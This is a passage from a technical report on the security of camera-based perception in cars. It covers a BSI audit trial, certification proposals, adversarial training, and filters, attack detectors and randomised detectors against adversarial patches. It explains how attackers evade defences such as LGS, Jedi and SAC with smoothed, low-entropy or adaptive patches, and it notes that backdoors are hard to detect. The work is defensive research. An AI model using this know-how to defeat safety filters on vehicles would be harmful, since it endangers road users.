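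Each requirement also has a recommendation for each risk level in ISO 26262. These levels run from A, the lowest, to D, and depend on how often a hazard can arise, how well people can control it and how badly it could injure them. An auditor can therefore select the requirements that match the risk of a particular function.

For the trial, Alagarswamy and colleagues compared ten functions, including collision avoidance, lane keeping and driver monitoring. They chose a traffic sign assistant, which shows signs to the driver but does not control the car. They rated its relevance to safety as low, but they could test it with the resources they had because it needed only a small model and public data.

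The team audited a model it had built itself instead of a commercial product. They trained ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on the standard training images from a public collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They added no altered copies of the images and gave the model no special defence. The model labelled images of signs already cut out of the street scene, so the audit did not include the detector that finds the signs.

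For each requirement, the auditor follows three steps:

1. Choose any missing values, such as the lowest acceptable accuracy, and justify them.
2. Describe the test or the documents to examine.
3. Give a verdict of pass or fail.

Requirement 7 is that performance must stay within the allowed worst-case error. The team set the pass mark at an accuracy above 90% and simulated heavy rain as the worst case. The model failed, getting about 79% of 2,580 images right. With that many images, chance explains at most a couple of percentage points of the 11-point shortfall.

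The auditors then replaced the rain with an adversarial attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes the pixels in small steps, each chosen to increase the model's error, and keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit. Accuracy fell to about 21%, another clear failure. The auditors set this limit at 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, the attack could change each value by about 76 on a scale of 0 to 255, more than nine times the common limit of 8.

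The audit's result therefore depends heavily on values that the requirement does not specify. A much smaller limit would have made the attack easier to withstand, and the same model might have scored far better. The attack also altered the image digitally, which a person with a sticker cannot do. Alagarswamy and colleagues acknowledge that physical attacks are the larger threat and that testing against them matters more. They present the 90% mark as an example that experts would have to replace for a real product.

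A pass mark of 90% average accuracy can hide a dangerous failure, even if experts approve the figure. Suppose a stop sign appears in 100 camera frames as a car approaches, and the car misreads it in ten. If the errors are scattered, a tracker such as Apollo's, which drops an object after six misses in a row, will keep tracking the sign. If all ten errors occur in a row just before the braking point, the tracker will lose it. Accuracy is 90% in both cases, so the pass mark also needs to specify where errors may occur.

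The model passed the other two requirements. Requirement 30 calls for independent training, test and evaluation data. The auditors confirmed from the documents and code that the team had separated the data before training. Requirement 33 calls for an explanation of the model's decisions. The auditors used Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output, on 60 images per class. Those parts were in the centre, where the sign was.

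Neither pass gives much assurance against a backdoor. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* notes that backdoors are hard to find with images that lack the trigger. Independent datasets can all contain poisoned images if they come from the same contaminated source. The coloured maps can also miss a backdoor, because they may highlight the right part of every clean sign even when the model has one. Wallace Ruiz's supplier and integrity checks address this risk more directly, but they also depend on somebody knowing which source to trust.

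The trial was mainly useful for testing the audit procedure, and showed that an auditor can turn a broad requirement into a measurement and reach a verdict. It did not compare defended models with undefended ones, so it provides no evidence that any defence works. Alagarswamy and colleagues wanted later audits to use real hardware, test facilities and systems already in operation.

### From an audit procedure to a pass mark

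The follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was meant to produce concrete test criteria for future vehicle safety tests. B2B Cyber Security reported that ZF's AI laboratory would carry out the project for BSI by September 2024, with TÜViT as a partner. The result appears to be BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements*, dated 20 January 2025. As its title indicates, the document offers a process for deriving requirements and checking them in practice. A manufacturer or auditor can use the process to set a pass mark, but it does not by itself set a single pass mark for all cars.

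The guideline reached the UN body that prepares rules for automated vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists it among the documents for a meeting in Geneva that January, under an agenda item on AI in vehicles. The agenda item was for members to continue exchanging views, not to adopt a binding test. BSI has since drafted A5, a general framework for auditing AI, which the security consultancy usd describes as independent of any particular technology or application. A carmaker would therefore have to add its own tests for road signs and sensors.

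Wallace Ruiz has proposed another route, through SESIP, a certification scheme for connected devices and their components. His draft requirement can be written as a formula:

prediction error ≤ E for every attack of type A within limit P

The requirement leaves A, P and E blank. For the stop-sign recogniser, A might be printed stickers, P the share of the sign they may cover, and E the share of frames in which the model may misread it. He also notes that the scheme still needs a catalogue of attack methods, because without one two laboratories could test the same product against different attacks and both certify it.

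The proposed tests become harder at higher certification levels. At level 2, the tester may use random changes to the image or publicly available attack tools. Level 3 requires the latest attacks designed for the product's field, and levels 4 and 5 require formal or partly formal arguments that the model is robust. A model can tolerate random noise and still fail against an optimised patch, so a level 2 certificate based on random changes would be weak evidence that the model could withstand a determined attacker. A buyer offered such a certificate should ask for the values of A, P and E as well as the level.

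## Training the model on attacked examples

Adversarial training means attacking a model while it is learning and teaching it the right answer for the attacked images. The extra computation happens during training, so the finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one. However, this method mostly protects against attacks that resemble those used in training.

### The search and the update

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to make its average error on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces each image's error with the worst error that an allowed change to the image can cause:

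minimise over θ the average of [ the largest L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all allowed δ ]

Here x is a training image, y its correct label, δ the change and f the model. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct answer. For small pixel changes, "allowed" means no pixel value changes by more than a fixed limit, such as 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Nobody can check every allowed change, so the training program searches for a harmful one in small steps. For each batch of images, it does the following:

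1. Run the model on the images and calculate the loss (a forward pass).
2. Work back through the network to find out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss (a backward pass).
3. Move each pixel value a small step in the harmful direction, and pull back any value that has passed the limit.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3, for example until the program has done them ten times.
5. Run the model on the resulting images with their original labels, and adjust θ to reduce the loss.

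Steps 1 to 4 are projected gradient descent, the attack that the German auditors used on their sign recogniser. If each update changes a pixel value by 2 and the total change is limited to 8, a value of 100 can reach 108 after four updates. In the remaining six, it can decrease again if changes elsewhere in the image have made a lower value more harmful.

With ten search steps, each batch takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one, because each step takes one pass and the update takes another. A two-day training run therefore takes about three weeks.

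Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, use a shortcut called free adversarial training. A single backward pass gives the gradients for both the pixels and the parameters, so the method updates the attack and the model together. It repeats each batch eight times in a row but goes through the whole dataset an eighth as many times. They say the total computation is close to that of ordinary training. Training their version of the detector Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards.

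### Patches on an object detector

For an object detector, the loss covers the position of the boxes as well as the labels, and an attacker can put patches on several objects at once. Li and colleagues confine the change to the patches with a mask like the one in an attacker's patch formula:

minimise over θ the average of [ the largest L(f(x + mask × δ; θ), boxes and labels) over all |δ| ≤ β ]

The limit β can be large because a patch does not have to be invisible. In the main experiment, β was 64 steps out of 255, and each side of a patch was 28% as long as the diagonal of the object's box. On a stop sign 100 pixels wide and high, such a patch is 40 pixels across and covers 16% of the box. The program divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half where changes affect the loss most.

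If the patch always sat in the same place on an object, the detector could learn to find objects by looking for patches. Li and colleagues therefore place the patch at a random position inside the box and leave about half of the objects without one. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, warn that if too many training objects carry a patch, the detector treats it as part of the object and reports more objects that are not there. These false detections could make a car brake unnecessarily.

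Searching for the most harmful position for a patch takes a lot of computation. One earlier method, designed for classifiers, tries several positions at every search step. If a street scene contains ten objects and the method takes ten steps with four candidate positions, it needs 500 passes for a single update. Li and colleagues avoid this search by picking the position at random and using the gradient only to choose the squares within the patch.

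Bayer and colleagues save computing time in another way. They optimise a few patches in advance, which takes about three and a half hours per patch, and paste them onto a quarter of the people in the training images. Training then runs at almost its normal speed, but it uses the same few patches throughout instead of a new attack for every batch.

### Stop signs, people and cars in one comparison

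In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared adversarial training with several other defences, including one of their own that randomises the model. They used a small version of the YOLO detector. They took 256 images of stop signs and 426 of people from COCO, a public collection of photographs, and also collected 244 frames of stop signs, 505 of traffic lights and 218 of cars.

The researchers added the patches digitally, with one attacked object per frame. They counted an attack as successful in a frame if the detector missed the object, gave it the wrong label or placed its box badly. The stop-sign attacks included RP2, the sticker method by Eykholt and colleagues, and SysAdv, which Wang and colleagues designed for the stretch of road before the braking point. The table shows the attack success rate per frame for the undefended detector and for one trained on stop signs with patches.

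| Object | Attack | Undefended | Trained on stop-sign patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | RP2 | 70.1% | 15.3% |
| Stop sign | FTE | 85.1% | 18.7% |
| Stop sign | SysAdv | 72.8% | 19.0% |
| Stop sign | SysAdv with a smooth texture | 37.5% | 9.3% |
| Person | Rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% |
| Person | Square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% |
| Traffic light | Patch flush with the light | 44.3% | 23.4% |
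| Traffic light | Wide patch | 72.9% | 48.3% |
| Car | Patch in a fixed position | 91.3% | 61.4% |
| Car | Patch in a free position | 86.8% | 50.4% |

Training on stop-sign patches worked well for stop signs, helped somewhat with traffic lights and cars, and did not help with people. The trained detector did worse than the undefended one against the square patch on people. The difference was about 25 of 426 images, so chance may explain part of it.

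The stop-sign results probably overstate the protection this method gives, because Wu and colleagues built the patches against the undefended detector. An attacker who optimised a patch against the adversarially trained detector would have a better chance of succeeding.

An outdoor test supports the stop-sign result. The researchers fixed a printed SysAdv patch to a real sign on a private road and approached it in a vehicle carrying a camera. The undefended detector failed in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m from the sign and in every frame between 8 and 4 m. The detector trained on stop-sign patches performed about as well as the two versions of the researchers' own defence, which failed in 2.5% and 5.8% of frames on average. A detector trained on patches placed on people did much worse. The paper's closed-loop results cover only the undefended detector and the researchers' own defence,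 so they do not show whether a car with the adversarially trained detector would have stopped.

### Why the protection stays narrow

Each update reduces the loss only for the objects the program attacks and the changes its search allows. A detector could learn to recognise a patched stop sign from the parts the patch leaves uncovered, such as the corners of the octagon, but that would not help it find a person with a patch on the chest. It might also learn to give less weight to garish textures in general. This would explain the partial improvement for traffic lights and cars, but Wu and colleagues did not test what the detector had learnt.

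How well this training protects a detector depends on the kind of attack as much as on the object attacked. Wu and colleagues also covered whole stop signs with a semi-transparent pattern instead of a solid patch. At opacities up to 30%, the detector trained on solid stop-sign patches no longer outperformed their own defence. At higher opacities, all the detectors did badly.

Li and colleagues tested person detectors against a patch and two kinds of clothing covered in adversarial textures. They optimised each attack with knowledge of the defence and measured average precision on a scale of 0 to 100.

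| Training | Patch | Clothing texture (AdvTexture) | Camouflage clothing (AdvCaT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Patches and faint noise over the whole image | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| The same, with patches limited to the most sensitive squares | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone achieved nothing, even against a patch. Most of the gain against the patch came from adding noise of at most 4 steps out of 255 to the whole image, probably because it made the detector less sensitive everywhere and not just where the training patches happened to be. (Two of the paper's tables give 63.3 instead of 60.2 for the last AdvTexture result, which does not affect the comparison.)

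The same training method can also work differently on another detector. On DN-DETR, a newer detector, the full method reached only 16.8 against AdvTexture. On a third detector, FCOS, training with faint noise alone reduced the score against the patch from 53.9 to 29.9, but raised the scores against the two kinds of clothing from almost zero to 30.1 and 17.7. A buyer therefore can't rely on results for one detector to judge another.

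Training on a larger patch can weaken the protection. When Li and colleagues doubled the training patch's side length in a simpler version of their method, the score fell from 78.3 to 63.4 against the patch and from 50.8 to 24.6 against AdvTexture. They suspect that such a large patch obscures too much of the object for the detector to learn from, or that the model lacks the capacity to cope with it.

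Attackers can cover a whole vehicle, as well as a person, with an adversarial pattern. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed such a pattern for a car and tested it on systems that combine images from several cameras into a map of the surroundings. On a real car, the pattern hid the vehicle in 51.2% of the cases in which those systems detected it with normal paint, even though the researchers had no access to the models. In their simulation, a small adversarial patch had hardly more effect than ordinary paint. A defender who trained and tested only with small patches could easily miss this weakness.

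### The cost in clean accuracy

Wu and colleagues found that training on stop-sign patches lowered mAP on clean images from 0.562 to 0.539, a relative loss of about 4%. On a stricter measure that also requires tightly placed boxes, the loss was nearly 7%. For people, Bayer and colleagues found a drop from 0.59 to 0.58. Li and colleagues found a drop from 96.2 to 95.4 on one set of images, but a rise from 86.4 to 92.5 on another set, which showed computer-generated people in front of real backgrounds.

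Image classifiers trained against small changes to every pixel lose more accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 of them with ordinary models, using results from RobustBench, a public ranking of models under standard attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the most robust model gets 93.6% of clean images and 75.3% of attacked ones right, while the best ordinary model gets 99.5% of clean images right. One of RobustBench's lists includes an ordinary model with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% on attacked ones.

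Part of that gap exists because the ordinary model has a better design. When Bunzel compared only models with the same network design, adversarial training lowered accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

Researchers disagree about whether such a loss is unavoidable. Those who think it is argue that some useful features are easy for an attacker to alter. Suppose that the outline of a sign identifies it correctly in 95% of images and that its fine texture raises this to 99%, but an attacker can change the texture. A model that depends on the texture gets 99% of clean images right but fails under attack, while one that ignores it gets 95% right with or without an attack. If these are the only features available, no training method can achieve 99% on both clean and attacked images.

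Others argue that better features exist but that current models are too small, or have seen too few images, to learn them. People can read a sign with faint noise on it, so the information must be in the picture. Bunzel's results offer some support for this view. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, and the loss of accuracy there is much larger, although telling a hundred classes apart is also harder. The gap between robust and ordinary models has also narrowed over the years, but in the most recent year robust models on average still trailed the best ordinary model by more than 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet.

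Two robust models in the comparison each did about 0.4 points better than their ordinary counterparts, but neither case is convincing evidence that the loss can be avoided. Bunzel had to use a related network as the counterpart for one, and the ordinary model for the other came from an older training recipe that has since been improved.

Li and colleagues consider this an open question for patches on object detectors. The losses measured so far may be small because a patch covers little of the image and many training objects have no patch. Public rankings are of limited help because RobustBench tests classifiers against small pixel changes, not detectors against patches, and the newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024. A carmaker can get a more relevant figure by training the same detector with and without attacked examples and comparing the two versions on ordinary road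 scenes.

### When to use it and how to spot overfitting

Adversarial training is a sensible choice for a maker that can name the objects and attacks that concern it most, can retrain the model and has little computing power to spare in the car. The stop-sign recogniser facing stickers and posters is one such case. A detector that has to protect every kind of road user needs much broader training and probably other defences. A fleet operator that buys its model usually cannot retrain it, but can ask the supplier which objects and attacks the training included.

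Even a small loss on clean images can outweigh the benefit if attacks are rare. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the detector found 50.3% of real objects in clean images after the training, down from 51.5%, while the success rate of SysAdv on stop signs fell by 53.8 percentage points. If both changes applied to stop signs, the training would reduce total errors only when more than about one sign in 46 carried a patch.

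Real attacks are probably far rarer than that, so the case for adversarial training depends on how dangerous the errors are as well as how many there are. A tracker can fill in scattered missed detections, but a patch can hide a sign for many frames in a row. The figures for clean images also average over 80 kinds of object, so a carmaker should repeat the calculation for stop signs alone and then check how often the car fails to stop.

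The detector may also overfit, learning to withstand the patches in its training data and little else. Bayer and colleagues studied this by attacking and retraining a YOLOv10 detector for five rounds. They tested it with patches made in the same way as the training patches but kept out of training, and used plain grey squares to measure how much of the damage came just from covering part of a person.

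With one new training patch per round, the retrained detectors withstood patches made for the original detector better than the original did, but patches optimised on the retrained detectors still worked. Across all combinations of detector and patch, average precision was 0.10 lower than the 0.52 measured with grey squares. When the researchers trained on three patches per round but used only the latest ones, each new detector did worse than its predecessor against the previous round's patches. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training data prevented this, but new patches still made the detectors somewhat less effective.

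These experiments suggest several checks that a maker can run and a buyer can ask for:

| Test | Sign of overfitting |
|---|---|
| New patches made in the same way as the training patches | They still hide objects, while the training patches no longer do |
| Patches from earlier rounds of training | The newest detector misses more objects than the previous one |
| Patches placed where there is no object | The detector reports an object there |
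| Grey squares of the same size | The detector finds objects more easily with an adversarial patch than with a grey square |
| Other objects, textures and patch sizes | The detector does no better than an undefended one, or does worse |
| Patches optimised on the trained detector | The success rate returns to nearly what it was without the defence |

The attacks chosen for training also go out of date. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues say the main difficulty is selecting examples that represent what a model will face. They recommend repeating the training periodically as new attacks appear. Each repeat produces a different model, so the maker has to measure clean accuracy again before sending the update to cars.

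## Filtering images, raising alarms and randomising the model

A fleet operator that cannot retrain its object detector can still add software around it. A filter cleans each camera image before the object detector processes it, and an attack detector checks the images and raises an alarm if it finds signs of an attack. A manufacturer with access to the model can also randomise it, so that an attacker cannot predict which version will process an image. All three defences take computing time in the car, and each relies on an assumption about what an attack looks like or what the attacker can find out.

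### What each filter assumes

JPEG compression, the simplest filter, relies on attacks consisting of fine detail. The software compresses the camera image as a JPEG, then decompresses it. Compression splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily, which weakens faint pixel noise. Patches designed for the road are coarse and strong, so most of their pattern survives compression.

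Local gradient smoothing (LGS) relies on patches having sharp edges. It measures how abruptly the image changes from pixel to pixel and smooths the areas with the greatest changes. A patch with soft colour transitions has few such areas, and attackers can produce one by penalising abrupt changes while they optimise the patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an easy way to get round LGS. LGS also blurs real edges, such as the lettering on a sign.

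Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, trained a network to recognise patches. Their filter, SAC, works in three steps:

1. The network marks every pixel that seems to belong to a patch.
2. A completion step extends the marks to whole squares.
3. The program blacks out the marked area and passes the image to the object detector.

In step 2, the program tries squares of several sizes at every position and covers a square if

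number of pixels where the square and the marks differ / area of the square ≤ γ

Suppose a patch measures 100 by 100 pixels, and the network misses 800 of its 10,000 pixels and wrongly marks 100 outside it. The difference is 900 pixels, or 9%, so with γ at 10% the program covers the whole patch. If the network marks nothing, the difference is 100% and the patch stays in the image. SAC therefore depends on new patches resembling those in its training data, 55,000 images with square patches, closely enough for the network to mark them.

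The fourth filter, Jedi, assumes that patches have high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values in a small window are:

entropy = − sum over all values v of p(v) × log₂ p(v)

The term p(v) is the share of pixels in the window that have the value v. A plain red window has an entropy of 0, one split evenly between red and white has 1 bit, and one in which 256 values appear equally often has 8 bits. Optimised patches tend to have high entropy, but so do foliage and gravel. A patch with few colours can escape the filter. Zheng and colleagues argue that Jedi is harder to get round than LGS, because lowering a patch's entropy also makes the patch less effective.

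### How the filters performed

Wu and colleagues tested the four filters in the same comparison as the adversarially trained detector, again with patches optimised against the undefended detector. The table shows the attack success rate per frame.

| Object | Attack | Undefended | JPEG | LGS | SAC | Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | RP2 | 70.1% | 68.2% | 49.0% | 70.1% | 67.8% |
| Stop sign | FTE | 85.1% | 80.8% | 64.4% | 85.1% | 78.9% |
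| Stop sign | SysAdv | 72.8% | 75.1% | 52.1% | 72.8% | 65.5% |
| Stop sign | SysAdv with a smooth texture | 37.5% | 36.0% | 41.4% | 37.5% | 48.3% |
| Person | Rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.4% | 56.3% | 63.5% | 58.7% |
| Person | Square patch | 58.7% | 56.7% | 29.8% | 12.4% | 33.2% |
| Traffic light | Patch flush with the light | 44.3% | 42.4% | 16.7% | 5.7% | 26.1% |
| Traffic light | Wide patch | 72.9% | 76.5% | 35.1% | 13.1% | 54.7% |
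| Car | Patch in a fixed position | 91.3% | 89.5% | 64.8% | 64.4% | 88.2% |
| Car | Patch in a free position | 86.8% | 88.1% | 66.7% | 53.4% | 87.3% |

SAC cut the success rate of the square patch on people from 58.7% to 12.4%, but it did not change the success rates of the four stop-sign attacks. The network probably marked nothing important on those signs. Wu and colleagues explain that SAC suits square patches with a noisy texture and can miss realistic-looking ones with irregular shapes.

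Shape is probably not the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues found that SAC, although trained on square patches, also worked against rectangles, circles and triangles that had the same kind of optimised pattern. Zheng and colleagues retrained it on a much more varied collection of patches. Against AdvCloak, a type of patch missing from that collection, the average precision for detecting people rose from 4.2 to 71.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. The variety of the training data therefore matters a great deal.

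Tests can miss this weakness. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) measured SAC's detection of attacks with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. SAC scored 0.996 on one set of 819 attacked images and 0.000 on another set of 75. A supplier that tested only on the first set could truthfully report near-perfect detection.

The smooth version of SysAdv partly supports the argument for Jedi. Without any defence, smoothing the patch roughly halved its success rate, from 72.8% to 37.5%. But with Jedi on, the smooth patch succeeded in 48.3% of the 256 images, about 28 more than without it. LGS also let the patch succeed more often, but only in about 10 more images, which may be chance. Both filters probably left much of the patch in place and damaged the sign's edges and lettering.

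Natural-looking patches cause a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds on people. Both were weak attacks, leaving the undefended detectors with an average precision above 70, compared with 34 for an older, noisier patch. SAC changed those results by less than 0.2 points, and DIFFender, a filter based on an image generator, lowered one of them by 6 points. The researchers found that natural-looking and noisy patches differ little in fine detail, and concluded that filters miss the natural ones because their overall appearance is different.

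Liu and colleagues also tested SAC on 138 photographs of printed patches meant to make a detector report a particular object, an appearing attack. With SAC, the attack's success rate fell from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 photographs to 3. These numbers are small, and the researchers had trained SAC for this test on photographs of other patches from the same collection.

### What the filters cost

LGS lowered mAP on clean images from 0.562 to 0.472 in the tests by Wu and colleagues, a relative loss of 16%. JPEG lowered it to 0.537 and SAC only to 0.558. The researchers did not measure Jedi's effect on clean images because the only version they had was written for other software.

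Running the detector with LGS took 1.1 times as long as running it alone, compared with 5.6 times with SAC and 6.7 times with JPEG. On a computer that normally processes 67 images a second, SAC would reduce the rate to about 12. Running time also depends on the implementation, since LGS took more than 0.8 seconds per image in tests by Zheng and colleagues. Jedi took about 3.4 seconds, far too long for a moving car.

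Newer filters do better on images of people. Zheng and colleagues compared nine defences on eleven detectors, and the best, NutNet, raised average precision from 31 to 77 while taking 71 milliseconds per image. PAD came close to that score but needed about 30 seconds per image. In photographs of printed patches, it also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. A filter that blacks out a pedestrian hides them from the detector, just as an attack would, so a buyer should ask how often it covers real road users as well as how many patches it finds.

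None of these results covers an attacker who designs a patch to get past the filter. Liu and colleagues tested this with patches of 100 by 100 pixels. Without a defence, the detector's mAP was 14.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. JPEG raised it to 37.2 against attackers who ignored the filter, but only to 18.0 against those who took it into account. For LGS the figures were 35.2 and 15.9, and for SAC they were 45.0 and 44.0. However, Zheng and colleagues later found that their own attack, which took SAC into account, bypassed it easily. JPEG and LGS are therefore poor choices as the only defence for the stop-sign recogniser, whose threat model assumes that the attacker knows the defence. SAC needs retraining on realistic sign stickers and a new test before anyone relies on it.

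### AD², an alarm for end-to-end driving

An attack detector warns the rest of the system and leaves the image unchanged. Many attack detectors check the object detector's boxes or scores, which an end-to-end driving model may not produce. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack detector that needs only the camera images, so a carmaker can add it without changing the driving model.

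AD² compares the current images from three cameras with overlapping views to the previous ones. A small network condenses each image into 64 numbers. One part of the model checks whether the images from the three cameras are consistent with each other, and another checks whether the scene has changed abruptly since the last frame. The final part labels the current images as normal or as showing one of three attacks.

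The first attack blurs the image, imitating sound waves that disturb a camera's stabiliser. Another adds coloured strips, as electromagnetic interference can, and the third makes small changes to pixel values so that an object detector reports objects that do not exist. Sahu and colleagues tried all three on two driving models in a simulated town. They used a driving score that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence:

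driving score = percentage of route completed × product of the penalties

Each collision with another vehicle, for example, multiplies the score by 0.6. The driving model Transfuser scored 100 without an attack and 0.13 when the blur affected every frame. When the blur affected only one frame in eleven, about two a second, the car finished the route but had two collisions, giving a score of 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. The other two attacks had less regular effects. The second driving model, Interfuser, scored higher in some attacked runs than in its run without an attack. All the scores come from one route of 1,130 m, so they are a weak basis for ranking the attacks.

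AD² labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 normal ones. CyberDet, the best of the detectors it was compared with, labelled 98.1% correctly. AD² is small, with 1.1 million parameters, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card.

However, the test samples came from the same simulator as the training samples and contained the same three attacks, with only the route changed. The result shows that AD² can recognise these attacks on a new route, but not that it can recognise new attacks. Sahu and colleagues also tried methods that learn only what normal images look like. These methods identified the blur but could not reliably separate the other two attacks from normal images.

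The researchers did not test AD² on stickers or patches. It would probably miss many of them, because a sticker on a stop sign looks much the same to every camera and stays there from one frame to the next.

Sahu and colleagues assumed that attackers do not know about the detector. They argue that getting past it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which are hard to produce amid background interference. That is plausible for the blur and the coloured strips, but it does not apply to the third attack, which alters pixel values directly. An attacker with that much access could adjust the same values to fool AD² too.

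### How many false alarms a car can tolerate

An attack detector makes a decision on every frame, so even a tiny error rate adds up. Suppose a camera delivers 20 frames a second and the detector raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal frames:

20 × 3,600 × 0.001 = 72 false alarms an hour

That is more than one a minute. If the car meets a real attack once in 1,000 hours of driving, it will raise about 72,000 false alarms for each one. A driver would soon ignore the warnings, and a driverless car that stopped for each of them would be useless.

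AD² raised no false alarms on its 1,780 normal samples, but a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would also have about a 17% chance of raising none (0.999 to the power of 1,780), assuming independent errors. To show with 95% confidence that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm an hour, testers need about three hours of normal driving, or 216,000 frames, without a false alarm. The test drives should also include low sun, rain and a dirty lens, since these can resemble an attack.

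A car can reduce false alarms by responding only after three consecutive frames raise an alarm. If errors were independent between frames, the example rate would fall from 72 false alarms an hour to about one every 14,000 hours. In practice, low sun can affect hundreds of consecutive frames, so the improvement will be much smaller. Waiting for two more frames takes a tenth of a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 m.

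The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what the car does after an alarm. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that parks the car safely, but leave this to future work. If any alarm makes the car stop, an attacker can stop it by triggering the detector. Slowing down slightly or relying more on another sensor does less harm when the alarm is false.

### AdROD's changing set of detectors

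An attacker normally optimises a patch against one fixed model, and the patch may work less well on a model with different parameters. AdROD, a defence by Wu and colleagues, takes advantage of this by generating a new set of object detectors for every frame. An attacker may know the whole method but not the random numbers that produce the next set.

A hypernetwork, a network that produces the parameters of another network, generates the detectors. Producing every parameter of the small YOLO detector would take a hypernetwork with 635 million parameters. AdROD instead keeps the original detector and generates only a compact change to each layer:

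new weights = original weights + B × A

A full replacement for a layer with 256 × 256 weights contains 65,536 numbers. AdROD instead generates two matrices, B (256 × 4) and A (4 × 256), which together contain 2,048. This reduces the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters. Wu and colleagues trained it on ordinary images without patches, rewarding accurate detection and penalising detectors whose weights were too similar.

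Different weights alone gave little protection, so AdROD also scrambles the image differently for each detector, which breaks up the patch's pattern in different ways. It divides the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and rearranges the pixels within each block, in a different order for each colour channel. The random numbers that determine a detector's weights also determine its scrambling, so the detector learns to process images scrambled that way.

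On stop signs with the SysAdv patch, the attack success rate was 61.3% when AdROD changed only the weights, 49.8% when it changed only the images, and 19.5% when it changed both. But at this stage AdROD kept every object reported by any detector, including many that did not exist, and mAP on clean images was only 0.424.

AdROD keeps every box with a confidence of at least 0.5. Of the remaining boxes, it keeps only the ten on which the detectors disagree most. It does this because a patch seldom fools all the detectors equally, whereas they tend to give similar scores to a false detection.

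If four of ten detectors give a patched stop sign an object score of 0.45 and the other six give it 0.05, the variance, a measure of the scores' spread, is 0.038. If five detectors give an advertising board 0.35 and five give it 0.45, the variance is 0.0025. AdROD therefore ranks the stop sign well above the board. It then adds the original detector's results from the unscrambled image to recover objects obscured by the scrambling. These steps raise clean mAP to 0.541, compared with 0.562 for the undefended detector.

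The next table compares AdROD in continuous mode with whichever of the four filters did best against each attack. It again shows attack success rates per frame.

| Object | Attack | Undefended | Best filter | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | RP2 | 70.1% | 49.0% (LGS) | 18.0% |
| Stop sign | FTE | 85.1% | 64.4% (LGS) | 21.8% |
| Stop sign | SysAdv | 72.8% | 52.1% (LGS) | 19.5% |
| Stop sign | SysAdv with a smooth texture | 37.5% | 36.0% (JPEG) | 15.3% |
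| Person | Rectangular patch | 68.5% | 56.3% (LGS) | 17.2% |
| Person | Square patch | 58.7% | 12.4% (SAC) | 8.8% |
| Traffic light | Patch flush with the light | 44.3% | 5.7% (SAC) | 9.6% |
| Traffic light | Wide patch | 72.9% | 13.1% (SAC) | 20.2% |
| Car | Patch in a fixed position | 91.3% | 64.4% (SAC) | 24.7% |
| Car | Patch in a free position | 86.8% | 53.4% (SAC) | 28.8% |

SAC did better than AdROD on traffic lights, and adversarial training on stop-sign patches did slightly better on stop signs, by 0.5 to 6 percentage points. AdROD's advantage is that it worked on all four kinds of object without having seen a patch in training. AdROD's developers measured these rates using patches optimised against the undefended detector, so the rates don't measure how well AdROD copes with an attacker who prepares for it.

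### AdROD's running cost and gaps

In continuous mode, AdROD runs ten generated detectors on every frame and takes about 13 times as long as the undefended detector. On NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Xavier embedded computer, this reduces the rate from 66.9 to 5.4 frames a second. At 30 mph, the car then travels about 2.5 m between processed images. With a tracker that needs four detections in a row, such as Apollo's, the car would travel about 7.4 m between the first and the fourth, compared with 2 m at 20 frames a second. Running fewer detectors reduces the time almost in proportion, but AdROD then stops fewer attacks.

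An on-demand mode avoids most of this extra running time. The original detector runs alone while a tracker predicts where each object should appear next. Real objects usually shrink into the distance or move out of view gradually, whereas a patch can make a nearby sign vanish suddenly. If an object disappears abruptly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD runs the generated detectors one at a time until it finds the object again. This mode adds about 3% to the running time when nothing is wrong. During an attack, it processes an average of 13.9 frames a second.

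The on-demand mode can only recover an object that the original detector has already found. If a patch hides a stop sign from the moment it comes into view, the tracker has no record of the sign and the extra detectors never start. Wu and colleagues consider such complete hiding difficult in practice and suggest running the extra detectors at regular intervals as a fallback.

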